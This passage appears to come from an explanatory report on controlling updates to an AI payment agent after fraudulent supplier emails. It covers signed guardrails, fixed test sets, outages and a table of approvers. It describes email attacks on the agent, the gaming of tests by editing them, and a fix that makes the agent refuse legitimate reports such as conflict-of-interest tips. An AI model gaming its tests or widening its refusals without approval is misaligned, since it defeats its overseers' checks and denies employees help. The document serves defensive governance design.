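| 3:00 a.m. | A language model drafts a guardrail that holds approval requests containing unverified claims | Nobody yet; the draft cannot run |
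| 8:30 a.m. | An analyst phones the suppliers and confirms the fraud | The analyst |
| 9:00–11:30 a.m. | The first draft fails its tests and a second passes | A test program with fixed limits |
| Noon | Two of the three approvers sign the second draft | The head of security and an engineer |
| 12:30 p.m. | One branch installs the guardrail | The updater, following a signed plan |
| 3:00 p.m. | Ten branches have it | The updater, if no fault has appeared |
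| 6:00 p.m. | All 20 branches have it | The updater, if no fault has appeared |
| Wednesday, 2:11 a.m. | The hold on account changes expires | Nobody; the expiry was part of the signed response |

The tests use 500 known attacks and 2,000 genuine approval requests that neither the agent nor the drafting model can edit. A draft has to catch at least 95% of the attacks and hold at most 1% of the genuine requests. These limits are the same for every version. The first draft holds 60 genuine requests, or 3%, because honest suppliers also mention phone calls. The second holds 14, or 0.7%, and catches 481 attacks, or 96.2%. The approvers read the 14 requests before they sign, because they can't see from the percentage alone whether all 14 came from the same supplier.

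The permanent fix takes almost 16 hours, but because of the temporary hold, this delay costs much less than the overnight wait in the earlier cost comparison. The three known frauds cannot succeed in the meantime, and a similar attempt on another supplier would probably set off the same alarm. The company therefore has time for a review, two signatures and a trial in one branch.

Afterward, the analyst adds the three emails to the test set. This change also needs signatures, because anyone who can edit the tests can make a bad guardrail pass.

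### If the approvers are out of reach

Suppose the link between the branches and the approvers fails at 2:30 a.m., perhaps because the attacker cut it. The new guardrail cannot get its signatures, so the agents keep using the last signed version. They could also switch to a stricter filter that the approvers had signed in advance, as in the two-repository design.

The hold is due to expire on Wednesday at 2:11 a.m. with no fix in place, and the difficult decision is whether to extend it. An attacker can outlast a hold that expires by keeping the link down for a day. But if every hold continues until the link returns, an attacker can provoke a hold, cut the link and stop the company's payments indefinitely.

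The company can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what should happen to each kind of hold when nobody is reachable. A hold on account changes can continue, because suppliers still receive money in their old accounts. The minimum service should replace a hold on all payments. The approvers would sign these defaults along with the list of responses, so the agent would not have to choose a default during an attack.

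ASD's ACSC advises that agents should stop and escalate to a human reviewer when they are uncertain, but this works only if a reviewer can respond, and many organizations may not be ready for that. *RSA 2026*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, previews a 2026 poll in which 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

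If the outage lasts, the approvers can sign the guardrail on a computer that still works and have someone carry the file to each branch. The updater checks the signatures the same way however the file arrives. When the link returns, anything the agents learned during the outage should arrive as a proposal that takes effect only after the usual approver accepts it.

### If the fix changes what the agent refuses

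In another version of the incident, the second draft also adds a sentence to the agent's instructions that tells it to ignore any email asking it to change or hold a supplier's payments. This would stop the attack, but it would also make the agent ignore an employee who writes that a director secretly owns one of the suppliers.

The tightening rule would allow this change without approval because the agent would do less than before. But a lasting refusal can affect whose interests the agent serves as much as a new permission can. Automatic tightening should therefore cover only temporary holds on named actions, and a person should approve any lasting change to what the agent refuses.

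The company needs a way to notice such changes. It could keep a second test set of 200 requests for which the finance director has recorded whether the agent should act, refuse or ask. If the new version answers 199 as before and differs only on the employee's email, it would score 99.5%, but the company should still stop the update because of that one difference. Two hundred cases can't cover everything, so edits to the agent's governing instructions should get a slower review even when every answer stays the same. The model that drafted the fix should not decide which review the fix gets.

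Engineers can split this fix. The guardrail goes out on Tuesday as planned, and the new sentence goes to the finance director and a compliance officer, who have five working days to decide on it. They might replace it with an instruction to forward such emails to someone outside the accounts department. If the fix were a retrained model, nobody could separate the two effects, so the whole update would have to wait while a person renewed the hold on account changes each day.

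### An approver for each kind of update

The table below is also a synthesis, and its times are examples for a company of this kind. No government agency or published standard prescribes it. "Fixed tests" are the two test sets from the incident, which only signed changes can alter.

| Update | Approver | Evidence required | Time allowed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary block | The head of security, in advance | A report that passes a fixed check and names a target found in the logs | Seconds; the block lasts up to 24 hours | It expires, or the on-call engineer signs to lift it |
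| Ordinary note in memory | None; the agent writes it | None beforehand; an employee checks a sample each week | Immediate | Delete the note and stop the agent from learning it again from the same email |
| Learned procedure in memory | An accounts employee who did not assign the task | The exact text, its source and a replay of old cases | One working day; unused until then | Delete the procedure and review payments that relied on it |
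| Detection rule | One analyst to add a rule; two to remove or relax one | Results on old mail and known attacks, with separate limits on misses and false alarms | Four hours | Restore the old rule under a new version number |
| Guardrail model | Two of three security approvers | Fixed tests, the source of the training data and a staged rollout | One day, behind a temporary block | Restore the last signed model |
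| Governing instructions | The finance director and a compliance officer | A comparison of the texts and every changed answer in the fixed tests | Five working days | Restore the old text and review decisions made under the new one |
| Model or its weights | The finance director and the head of security, who also issue a new grant | All fixed tests, new attacks and a trial in which people release every payment | Two to four weeks | Return to the old model, if the provider still offers it |
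| New or changed tool | The head of security and the owner of the data it can reach | A code review where possible and a list of everything the tool can affect | Three working days | Remove the tool and cancel its credentials |
| Narrower permission | Any one key holder | A stated reason | Minutes | Restoring it counts as a wider permission |
| Wider permission or higher limit | Three of five key holders | The business need and the largest loss it would allow | Two working days; the grant expires after six months | Any one key holder can withdraw it |
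| Signing keys or fixed tests | Three of five key holders | Identity checks in person for keys; a comparison of old and new cases for tests | One week, or a few hours after a theft | Sign a replacement with the remaining keys; if thieves hold three, visit each machine |
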